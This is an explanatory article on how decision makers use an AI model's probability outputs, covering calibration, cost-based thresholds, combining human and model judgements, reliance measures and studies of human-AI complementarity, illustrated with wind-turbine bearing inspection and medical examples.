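# How people use a model's probabilities when they decide: studies in energy, medicine, and image and fake-news classification

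## What it means to show a decision maker a probability

Many organisations use statistical models to help people decide about individual cases, such as whether a machine part needs replacing, which cancer a tissue sample contains, or whether a customer review is genuine. Usually the model gives the case a score, often a probability, and a person looks at both the score and the case before deciding. Researchers in medicine, engineering and human-computer interaction have run experiments on how people use these scores, mostly to find out whether people decide better with the score than without it, and better than the model alone.

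Suppose a wind turbine inspector must judge from a photograph whether a gearbox bearing, a part that holds a rotating shaft and lets it turn, is faulty. A technician took the photograph with an endoscope, a thin camera pushed into the gearbox. Reporting a fault means stopping the turbine and sending a crew, while missing one may mean a wrecked gearbox some months later. Beside the photograph, the screen displays "probability of fault: 0.70". A model trained on photographs of bearings whose condition was known computed this number from the image. The inspector, who makes the decision, may have information the model lacks, such as the turbine's age or a noise the technician mentioned, and the model may pick up patterns the inspector overlooks.

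The 0.70 is a *probability output*, the number between 0 and 1 that a model gives for a possible answer in one case. With only two possible answers here, the model's output for "sound" is 0.30. *Confidence* is the probability a model gives to the answer it ranks first. For this photograph it is also 0.70, but if the probability of a fault were 0.20, the model would rank "sound" first, with a confidence of 0.80. An inspector can't use a display that reads only "80%" without knowing which answer the number belongs to. When a model chooses among ten species of bird, the top answer may have a confidence of 0.30 and still be far more probable than any of the other nine.

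### From a probability to a label

Many systems never show the probability. The developer picks a threshold, usually 0.5, and the system shows only a *label*, such as "faulty" when the probability of a fault is above the threshold and "sound" when it is below. For example, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an experiment modelled on quality control in a chocolate factory. One version of the simulated AI told participants only whether it had detected a fault in a mould of chocolate bars.

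The second version in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* added a highlight over the presumed fault, which showed people where to look but still gave them no probability.

What a label leaves out depends on how far the underlying number deserves belief. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated answers prove true. Suppose the bearing model is well calibrated. Then of all the photographs to which it gives a 0.70 probability of a fault, about 70 in 100 do come from faulty bearings. Four photographs from such a model would look like this to two inspectors, one with the number and one with the label:

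| Probability of a fault | Label at a threshold of 0.5 | Confidence | Faulty bearings among 100 such photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | sound | 0.95 | about 5 |
| 0.45 | sound | 0.55 | about 45 |
| 0.55 | faulty | 0.55 | about 55 |
| 0.95 | faulty | 0.95 | about 95 |

The photographs at 0.55 and 0.95 get the same label. An inspector who stops the turbine each time will be wrong about 45 times in 100 in the first group and about 5 times in 100 in the second, but can't tell from the label which alarms deserve a second look. The photographs at 0.45 and 0.55 get opposite labels, even though their probabilities are close.

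An inspector who sees only a label is also stuck with the threshold the developer chose. The *decision threshold* is the probability above which acting costs less on average than not acting. It depends on the costs of a wasted crew visit and a wrecked gearbox, so it may not be 0.5. If the gearbox costs much more, the decision threshold might be 0.10, and the photograph at 0.45 would call for a crew even though its label is "sound". An inspector who sees the probability can apply this threshold and send one.

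### Three numbers that people call a probability

Suppose the inspector reads in a training leaflet that the model is "90% accurate", a figure based on a test in which it classified 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. In 100 of those photographs, oil on the bearing reflected the camera's light and caused glare. The model classified only 60 of these correctly, compared with 840 of the other 900, or about 93%. The model then gives a new photograph with glare a 0.95 probability of showing a fault.

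The inspector could reasonably put the model's chance of being right at 95%, 90% or 60%, depending on which figure they use. The 95% is the model's probability for this photograph. The 90% is the model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every photograph and so can't help anyone choose which ones to query. At most, it can make the inspector more or less willing to follow the model in general. The 60% is the model's accuracy on photographs with glare. It distinguishes them from photographs without glare, but it is the same for all photographs with glare. A *behaviour description* is a statement shown to the user of how accurate the model is on one kind of case, such as "the model is right on 60% of photographs with glare". The inspector can also learn from it that 0.95 may be too high for this photograph, since a model that is well calibrated over all its cases can be badly calibrated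 on one kind.

Because the numbers do different jobs, an experiment on one of them is not evidence about the others. People might ignore a 0.95 beside a photograph and still take a warning about glare to heart, or the reverse. Three studies that often come up together differ on exactly this point:

- Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to tell two types of liver cancer apart on microscope slides, and showed them a probability for each type with heatmaps of the image regions that best fitted each diagnosis.
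- Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked online workers to spot deceptive hotel reviews or to classify satellite images or birds, and showed those who had the AI its label and a stated overall accuracy of 90%, with behaviour descriptions in one condition.
- Shin, Han and Rhee (2021), in *AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems*, asked 54 technical inspectors to find bearing faults in endoscope photographs from wind turbines, with and without an AI whose on-screen output their abstract leaves unspecified.

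Only the liver study clearly concerns probability outputs. We don't know what inspectors saw in the wind-turbine study. Won Shin's master's thesis, *On the Effects of Image-based Algorithmic Suggestions to Bearing Fault Inspectors* (2019), apparently about the same experiment, calls the aid an "algorithmic suggestion", which could mean a label, a probability or a marked-up photograph. The turbine result therefore can't be taken as proof that probabilities help inspectors.

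Even a probability given for a single case may cover only part of what the user has to decide on. In the study by Kiani and colleagues, pathologists had to diagnose a whole slide, but each probability referred to a small patch of the slide that they had chosen to upload. A pathologist who uploaded several patches could therefore get several probabilities for one patient. To score the model alone, the researchers averaged each slide's patch probabilities and applied a cutoff of 0.5 to the average. They used the cutoff only for scoring, and the pathologists saw the probabilities themselves.

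### Following the model, and being right

*Reliance* is how far a person's final decision follows the model's output. A person can agree with the model without relying on it. If the model gives a fault probability of 0.95 and the inspector reports a fault, the inspector may have followed the model or may have seen an obvious crack. *Over-reliance* is following the model when the person would have done better not to, and *under-reliance* is departing from the model when following it would have been better.

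People can rely too little on a model's probabilities even when they have good reason to believe them. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that many radiologists who knew an AI's probabilities were well calibrated still overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

Whether a probability helps people make better decisions depends on how those decisions are judged. When a well-calibrated model gives its prediction a probability of 0.95, the prediction is wrong about one time in twenty. An inspector who follows one of these wrong predictions and stops a healthy turbine has made a mistake in hindsight, but may have made the best decision available at the time. An experimenter will count that decision against the inspector if they sort cases by whether the model turned out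 right, but not if they ask what the probability justified.

Two measures of these decisions are *sensitivity*, the share of actual positives that a person or model correctly identifies, and *specificity*, the share of actual negatives correctly identified. Suppose 10 of 100 bearings are faulty. An inspector who catches 8 of them and clears 72 of the 90 sound ones has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.80. An inspector who calls every bearing sound has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, yet has an accuracy of 90%, compared with the first inspector's 80%. Because specificity can rise while sensitivity falls, a finding that assistance raised specificity should be read alongside its effect on sensitivity.

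Medical studies often report an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of a correct decision with assistance divided by the odds without it. If the inspector is right on 80% of photographs alone, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If assistance raises that to 90%, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9, and the odds ratio is 9/4 = 2.25. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means that assistance made decisions less accurate. Readers also need the starting accuracy to judge the size of the gain, because going from 98% to 99% gives an odds ratio of about 2 even though accuracy rises by only one percentage point.

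*Complementarity* means that a person with the model scores higher than both the person alone and the model alone. Many claims that AI assistance helps are held to a lower standard. Suppose the inspector alone is right on 80% of photographs, the model alone on 88%, and the two together on 85%. The model has helped the inspector, but the operator would have got more correct answers by using the model alone. If the two together were right on 91%, they would show complementarity.

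### How experimenters find out what the model changed

Knowing whether the inspector relied on the model requires knowing what the same inspector would have decided about the same photograph without it. Nobody can observe both decisions under identical conditions, so each common experimental design uses a substitute for the missing decision.

In a *between-subjects* experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one display and compares the groups. Cabrera and colleagues did this with 225 participants, 25 for each combination of task and condition (no AI, AI alone, or AI with behaviour descriptions). Nobody sees the same case twice under different displays, so memory can't carry over from one condition to another. But people differ in skill, and with small groups a difference in skill can look like an effect of the display. The design can also show only that the group with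 the model did better on average, not that a particular inspector changed their mind about a particular photograph.

In a *crossover* experiment, each participant works under both conditions, in an order that varies between participants. The pathologists in the liver study diagnosed the same 80 slides in two sessions, with assistance on half the slides in the first session and on the other half in the second. The sessions were at least two weeks apart, a *washout period* meant to make the pathologists less likely to remember the slides. This design suited a study with only 11 pathologists of varying skill, whose unassisted accuracy ranged from 84% in one experience group to 97% in another. A between-subjects comparison of five people against six could easily have measured mostly differences in skill between the groups. A crossover can't remove ordinary inconsistency, however. A pathologist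 may read a hard slide differently on two days even without a model, and on a single slide that change looks the same as the model's influence.

The third design asks for the person's *own judgement first, then a revision*. The inspector looks at the photograph and records a probability of a fault, say 0.40. The model's 0.80 then appears, and the inspector settles on 0.50. Reliance on that photograph is the distance moved as a share of the distance available:

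(0.50 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.25

A result of 0 would mean that the inspector ignored the model, and 1 that the inspector adopted its number. Where the inspector gives only a label, the experimenter can count how often the inspector switched to the model's label after first giving a different one. The comparison takes minutes rather than weeks and can be made for each case, but asking for a first answer can influence the second. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, or may have studied the photograph harder than they would have with the model's number already in view, so the result may not carry over to a workplace where the number and the photograph appear together. The liver study fell between these two arrangements, because its pathologists had to look at a slide to choose a patch and could form an impression before seeing the model's output, but recorded a diagnosis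 only afterwards.

The share of cases that come with a score may also matter, whichever design the experimenter picks. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) mathematically describes a judge who has a default way of deciding from the facts of a case and who receives an algorithm's score for only some cases. In one version, the judge responds more to the algorithm as the share of cases with a score grows. The paper assumes this behaviour rather than measuring it, but the assumption is plausible. If people do respond this way, a trial like the liver study, where half the slides in each session came with assistance, would understate how closely an inspector follows the model once every photograph comes with a score.

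## Working out the best decision the probability allows

To judge whether an inspector relied too much on a model, researchers need to know how much reliance would have been right. They can't tell from the outcome alone, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. They need to calculate what an ideal user would have done with the same information. An ideal user combines their own judgement and the model's output into one probability of a fault, then compares it with the decision threshold. The threshold is easier to derive than the combined probability.

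### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the turbine stands offshore. Opening a sound gearbox wastes a boat trip, a crew's time and a day of electricity, which together cost 3 units. Another inspection is due next month and will catch most missed faults before they do serious damage, so a miss costs 2 units on average. Both figures are extra costs compared with the right decision for that bearing, so they exclude the price of repairing a real fault, which the operator pays sooner or later.

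Let *p* be the probability of a fault. Opening the gearbox loses 3 units only if the bearing is sound, so on average it costs (1 − *p*) × 3. Leaving it shut loses 2 units only if the bearing is faulty, so on average it costs *p* × 2. Opening is the cheaper choice when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

and solving for *p* gives the decision threshold:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

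Here the threshold is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60. If the two mistakes cost the same, it is 0.50. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is 0.10. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so an operator who can't price either mistake can still set a threshold by deciding how many wasted visits are worth one caught fault.

The same sums show how much a wrong choice costs on average. At a probability of 0.50, opening the gearbox costs 1.5 and leaving it shut costs 1.0, so an inspector who opens it loses an extra 0.5. At 0.80, opening it costs 0.6 and leaving it shut costs 1.6, so an inspector who leaves it shut loses an extra 1.0. At 0.60, the two choices cost the same.

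### Combining the inspector's judgement with the model's

In this fleet, 20% of photographs come from faulty bearings. This is the *base rate*, the probability of a fault before anyone has looked at the photograph. The inspector studies a photograph and puts the probability of a fault at 30%, and the model's output is 70%. Many people would average the two numbers to get 50%, which is below the threshold, and leave the gearbox shut.

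The better method uses odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. Under Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence is with a faulty bearing as with a sound one. The inspector started from the base rate and moved to 30%, so the likelihood ratio of what the inspector saw is the inspector's odds divided by the base-rate odds. The model's likelihood ratio is the model's odds divided by the base-rate odds.

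Now suppose the two pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense that among faulty bearings the inspector's sign is no more common when the model's sign is present than when it is absent, and the same holds among sound bearings. Then the likelihood ratios multiply. Starting from the base-rate odds and applying both, two of the three base-rate terms cancel, leaving

combined odds = inspector's odds × model's odds / base-rate odds

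Dividing by the base-rate odds is necessary because both judgements already include the base rate, and multiplying them counts it twice. For this bearing, the inspector's odds are 30/70, the model's are 70/30 and the base-rate odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The first two multiply to 1, and 1 divided by 0.25 is 4. Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the inspector should have the gearbox opened.

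It may look odd that 30% and 70% combine to something higher than either. But the inspector's 30% isn't a vote for "sound". The inspector began at 20% and saw something that raised the figure, so both sources found evidence of a fault. Counting photographs gives the same result. Suppose the inspector noticed discoloured metal and the model picked up a pattern of fine scratches:

| Among 1,000 photographs | Faulty bearings | Sound bearings | Share faulty |
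|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| With discoloured metal | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| With the scratch pattern | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| With both | 84 | 21 | 80% |

Discoloured metal appears on 60% of faulty bearings and 35% of sound ones. Because the signs are independent, the same percentages apply to bearings with scratches, so the last row has 84 of the 140 faulty ones and 21 of the 60 sound ones.

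Averaging goes wrong because it ignores the base rate. If half of all bearings were faulty, the formula would give 50%, the same as the average. If the base rate were 30%, the inspector's 30% would add no information, and the formula would give the model's 70%. To combine the numbers, the inspector therefore needs the base rate, which a screen reading "probability of fault: 0.70" doesn't show. The formula also assumes that both probabilities are well calibrated, and people's own probabilities often aren't.

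### When both sources saw the same thing

Independence is a strong assumption when an inspector and a model look at the same photograph. Suppose the model's 70% already reflects everything the inspector saw, including the discoloured metal. Then 70 in 100 photographs with these features come from faulty bearings, and the inspector's observation adds nothing. The best answer is 70%, and an inspector who multiplies the odds and arrives at 80% has counted the discoloured metal twice.

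Conversely, an experienced inspector may have noticed the scratches too and also know that the technician heard nothing unusual and that such scratches are common on new bearings of this make. If the inspector's 30% already reflects everything the model used, the model's probability adds no information and the best answer is 30%.

So the same two numbers can justify three different answers. The table compares them using the measure of reliance from the previous section, the distance the person moves as a share of the distance to the model's number:

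| What the sources share | Best probability | Ideal movement towards the model | Decision at a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 1.25 | open |
| The model uses all the inspector saw | 0.70 | 1 | open |
| The inspector knows all the model uses | 0.30 | 0 | leave shut |

The average, 50%, corresponds to a movement of 0.5, and it isn't the best answer in any of the three cases. An experimenter who sees an inspector move halfway can't call that over-reliance or under-reliance without knowing which case applies. When the evidence is independent, the right movement is greater than 1, even though that looks like over-reliance on the model.

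With these costs, it doesn't matter whether the answer is 70% or 80%, because both are above the threshold. If a miss cost only 1 unit, the threshold would be 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the difference would matter. The gearbox should then be opened if the evidence is independent (80%) and left shut if the model has already used what the inspector saw (70%).

Users can rarely tell how much the sources overlap. The screen shows the model's output but not which features of the image produced it. A heatmap narrows this down to a region, but doesn't show whether the model responded to the metal's colour or its texture. Inspectors may not be able to list what influenced their own judgement either. If the developer trained the model on inspectors' labels, the model may repeat their habitual mistakes, so that agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

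An organisation that keeps records can do better than an individual here. If inspectors write down a probability before they see the model's, and someone later checks the bearing, the operator can look up what share of bearings were faulty in past cases where the inspector gave about 30% and the model about 70%. That share already accounts for the overlap between the inspector's information and the model's, so nobody has to know where the overlap comes from. If there are too few cases for each pair of probabilities, a statistician can fit a formula that gives each source a weight. Economists studied the radiologists who overrode an AI's confident predictions by comparing them in this way with an ideal Bayesian user.

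### Following the model too often, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, used the idea of an ideal user to develop a way of analysing experiments. They were dissatisfied with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the AI's recommendation when it is correct and reject it when it isn't, because it can lead researchers to contradictory conclusions about the same data. If a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers often find that the mistakes came from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as relying on it too much.

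In their framework, a person first makes a recommendation alone, then sees the AI's recommendation, then chooses between the two. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Guo and colleagues then compare the person's average score with that of a rational decision maker under several conditions:

- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own first recommendation, whichever is better.
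- The *rational benchmark* is the score from choosing the better recommendation case by case, using everything on the screen and correct beliefs about how likely each is to be right.
- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark* is the best score available to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who picks the best cases on which to do so.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that the person and the AI can gain from working together. Guo and colleagues express two losses as fractions of this gap. *Reliance loss*, the benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, measures the harm from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss*, the mis-reliant benchmark minus the person's actual score, measures the harm from following the AI on the wrong cases.

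In an invented example, an inspector and a model give opposite labels to each of 100 photographs, and exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right on 56 of the 70 clear photographs. On the other 30, which have glare, the model is right on 9 and the inspector on 21. Always following the model gives 56 + 9 = 65 correct answers, which is the baseline. Following the model on the clear photographs and the inspector on those with glare gives 56 + 21 = 77, which is the benchmark. The gap between them is 12 correct answers.

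| | Photographs on which the model is followed | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 70 clear | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the model | all 100 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector A | 70 chosen at random | 56 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Inspector B | 70 clear, 20 with glare | 69 | 0.67 | 0 |

The scores for A and B are averages over many such sets of photographs. Inspector A follows the model as often as the ideal user does, yet scores lower than someone who never questions it. Telling A to trust the model more or less wouldn't address the problem, which is that A can't tell which photographs the model gets wrong. A behaviour description about glare might help A a great deal. Inspector B can tell which ones the model gets wrong but still follows it too often, and needs to act on that knowledge.

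Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave online workers four-option multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. The other three also saw an explanation of its first choice, of its top two choices, or of one or two depending on the case. All four groups did better than either the people or the AI alone, but none of the explanations produced a statistically significant improvement over the recommendation alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI, because explanations helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

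The re-analysis confirmed that people in all four groups followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the full benchmark in every group, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. People achieved only a small part of the possible gain, mainly because they accepted the AI's answer on the wrong questions. If that is right, an explanation that only made people more sceptical of the AI would have helped them little.

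The size of that shortfall is less certain than the finding about which kind of loss dominates. Almost every question in such an experiment is unique, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the recorded outcomes as if they were the true probabilities, which in effect lets the ideal user see the answers, and they describe the result as an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

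A second re-analysis shows why researchers should compute the benchmark before running an experiment. Lai and Tan (2019) had asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with various kinds of help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Guo and colleagues found that even the ideal user would have gained only marginally from the people's own judgements, so almost no complementarity was possible with any display. They also found that stating the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing a heatmap of the text, with similar reliance loss. The reason isn't obvious, since the overall accuracy is the same for every review. Perhaps people who know that the AI is usually right disagree with it mainly on the reviews they feel surest about.

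In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants read a defendant's profile, saw an algorithm's risk assessment, and gave both a probability that the defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed threshold linked the two answers. Guo and colleagues put both tasks on the same scale and found that people did better at giving probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. Apparently, a person can arrive at a reasonable probability and then lose some of its value when turning it into a decision. A system that asked the inspector for a probability and applied the threshold itself would avoid that loss.

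The framework has a clear limitation for probability outputs, which Guo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its ideal user chooses between two recommendations and can't combine them. Suppose the inspector's probability is 50% and the model's is 55%, with the same base rate of 20% and the same threshold of 60%. A user following either one would leave the gearbox shut, so there is no disagreement for the framework to analyse. But if the inspector's and the model's evidence is independent, the combined probability is about 83% and the gearbox should be opened, so a person who combined probabilities well could beat this benchmark.

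### How people with an AI compare with the better of the two

Few experiments report enough detail to separate the two losses, but many report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together, which is enough to check for complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that checked for it by pooling the results of earlier studies. It covered 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of its authors work.

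In a 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 on a scale called Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. The same analysis showed a gain of 0.64 over people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) restate both figures in *AutoAnalysis*. Both results can occur in the same experiment, since people can improve with a model's help and still score below it.

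Combinations of people and AI often disappointed when the task was to make a decision and showed more promise when it was to create something (MIT Sloan, 2024). Judging a photograph with a probability beside it is a task of the first, less promising kind. Combinations also did best where people alone outperformed the AI alone, which makes sense in light of the hotel reviews. When the AI is much stronger, the person has few useful corrections to offer and many chances to make a harmful one.

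Vaccaro and colleagues list human ability, AI ability and task type as the factors that the 2024 meta-analysis linked to complementarity. Displayed confidence isn't among them, but this is only weak evidence that showing people the AI's confidence doesn't help. The experiments differ in many ways besides the display, and the benefit of a probability depends on whether it is accurate and whether the user has information the model lacks. An average over all the experiments could easily hide a display that works well under some conditions.

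The 2026 analysis covers newer systems, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI such as chatbots and image generators. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less data, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The researchers used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, which may have introduced errors, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

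Still, the pattern from 2024 reappeared in almost entirely different experiments with much more capable systems. People haven't learned when to overrule AI just because it has become more capable. However, the new analysis provides little evidence about probability outputs. It excludes simple predictive models, and it doesn't cover the studies of liver slides, bearings and hotel reviews because none of them used generative AI.

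One objection is that participants often had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most hadn't been designed to let people learn from experience, for example by telling them after each case whether they had been right. Combined performance was somewhat better in studies that gave such feedback, though the evidence for this difference was tentative. When people were given explanations of the AI's output, the combination tended to outperform both the human and the AI alone if people also got feedback, and to fall short of the better of the two if they didn't. These are again comparisons between studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

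The objection is plausible given how the combination formula works. An inspector can't see how far the model's evidence overlaps with their own, but after a few hundred cases with known outcomes they might learn that their doubts about glare are usually justified and their doubts about discoloured metal aren't. They can't learn this in an experiment that never reveals the outcomes. Wind farm inspectors have a similar problem, because they hear about their false alarms much sooner than about their misses. A crew that opens a gearbox learns at once whether the bearing was faulty, but if the gearbox is left shut, nobody finds out until the next inspection or a breakdown.

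## Checking that the probabilities are accurate

The decision threshold and the formula for combining judgements work well only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If just half of the photographs marked 0.70 come from faulty bearings, an inspector with a threshold of 0.60 will open gearboxes that would be cheaper to leave shut. An operator that has photographs of bearings whose condition someone has checked can test the calibration before using the model.

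### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

The tester sorts the photographs into groups with similar probability outputs, counts the faulty bearings in each group, and compares their share with the stated probability. Suppose an operator does this with 1,000 photographs that played no part in training. To keep the sums short, this model gives only three different outputs:

| Stated probability of a fault | Photographs | Faulty bearings | Observed share | Gap |
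|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The model is *overconfident*, meaning that its probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than the outcomes justify. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

(800 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.085

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome for each photograph, averaged over all the photographs. A faulty bearing counts as 1 and a sound one as 0. A sound bearing marked 0.95 therefore adds 0.95² = 0.9025 to the total, while a faulty one marked 0.95 adds 0.0025. The average over all 1,000 photographs is 0.130, and lower is better.

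A well-calibrated model can still be useless. A model that gave every photograph a probability of 0.20, the fleet's base rate, would have a calibration error of 0, but nobody could use it to choose which gearbox to open. Its Brier score would be 0.160, worse than the overconfident model's, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model distinguishes faulty bearings from sound ones.

A model can also be accurate and badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to every photograph it labels faulty and 0.45 to every other, and each label is right 95% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.40, and its Brier score is 0.21. An inspector who took these probabilities literally and opened gearboxes only above a threshold of 0.60 would never open one. The developer can easily fix this by replacing 0.55 with 0.95 and 0.45 with 0.05, but no such replacement would help the model that always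 gives 0.20, because it gives every photograph the same probability.

Researchers therefore often split the Brier score into parts. One part, *reliability*, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share, so lower is better. Another, *resolution*, measures how far the groups' observed shares are from the base rate, so higher is better. In the table, reliability is about 0.012, so replacing each stated probability with its group's observed share would lower the Brier score by that amount, from 0.130 to 0.118.

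The test needs many checked cases. In a group of 100 photographs with a true fault rate of 50%, the observed share of faults will often be anywhere between 40% and 60%. The checked cases also have to include a random sample of the 800 photographs marked 0.05, because crews would not otherwise open those gearboxes.

### Correcting the numbers, and when the correction fails

Overconfidence often comes from training. The developer adjusts a neural network to give higher probabilities to the right answers in the training set. Once the network ranks the right answer first on nearly every training photograph, it can improve its training score only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1, but its accuracy on new photographs doesn't rise to match. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks can become overconfident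 in training. Newer image models are sometimes underconfident instead, as *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports for ConvNeXt.

The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*. A network computes a raw score for each answer, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, before this conversion. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the developer chooses the *T* that makes the true answers most probable on cases held back from training. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.50 and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

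For the overconfident bearing model, the best temperature is about 1.52. It changes outputs of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.95 to 0.13, 0.64 and 0.87, and reduces the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.052. The photographs stay in the same order and on the same side of 0.50, so the labels and their accuracy don't change. But decisions at another threshold can change. For example, if the threshold for opening the gearbox is 0.60, an output of 0.64 justifies opening it, but the adjusted value of 0.59 does not.

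After this correction, the middle group's probability is still above the threshold, at 0.64, although only half of its bearings are faulty. A single temperature can't fix this, because the model's probabilities are both too extreme and biased towards "faulty". *Platt scaling*, which shifts the logits as well as rescaling them, could turn the three outputs into 0.10, 0.44 and 0.70.

A temperature corrects for how over- or underconfident a model was on one set of cases, but the model's confidence may be off by a different amount on others. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested this with two collections of chest X-rays. On the first, the models were underconfident, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, between 0.75 and 0.82. On the second, these same temperatures did not consistently reduce calibration error, and they raised the models' confidence in their wrong predictions.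 In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not reduce the calibration error on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

*Beyond Overconfidence*, however, found that current image models kept their calibration much better than older ones on unfamiliar data. An operator still can't know whether its own model stays calibrated without checking it on cases from its own turbines. It also needs to check each important kind of case separately, since a temperature fitted to all photographs can leave the model as overconfident as before on those with glare.

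### What people do with miscalibrated confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. They asked 126 online participants whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants judged 30 more without learning whether they were right.

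A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during practice. Participants read whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and after each photograph they learned whether they had been right.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Adoption rate, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
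| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, people followed the percentages, so they accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the unconfident one. Only 26% of those using the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high, and only 29% of those using the unconfident AI noticed that it was too low.

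With help, about three quarters of people noticed that the AI was overconfident, but their accuracy hardly improved. Those who knew accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, since knowing that every percentage is too high doesn't show which answers to doubt. They trusted both its percentages and its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

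In their well-calibrated condition, Li and colleagues matched only the model's average confidence to its average accuracy. This is a weaker requirement than calibration at each percentage, so their results are best read as evidence about the general level of confidence.

### Adjusting the numbers to human habits

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that people can benefit from seeing a model's confidence exaggerated. Their participants changed their response only about half the time after seeing advice, even though the advice was usually better than their own judgement. The inspector in the earlier example, who starts at 0.30, ought to adopt the model's 0.70, because the model has used everything the inspector saw. An inspector who always moves halfway would stop at 0.50 and leave the gearbox shut. If the screen displayed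 0.92 instead, the same habit would take the inspector to 0.61, just over the threshold for opening it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. They first recorded how 49 to 79 people per task revised their answers after advice. From these records they trained one small network to predict whether a person would change an answer and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If *A* is the log-odds behind the original advice, the new confidence in the recommended label is

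1 / (1 + e^−(α|*A*| + β))

Here α stretches the confidence and β sets its minimum, but neither changes the recommended label. With β = 1, for example, the confidence shown with the advice is never below about 0.73.

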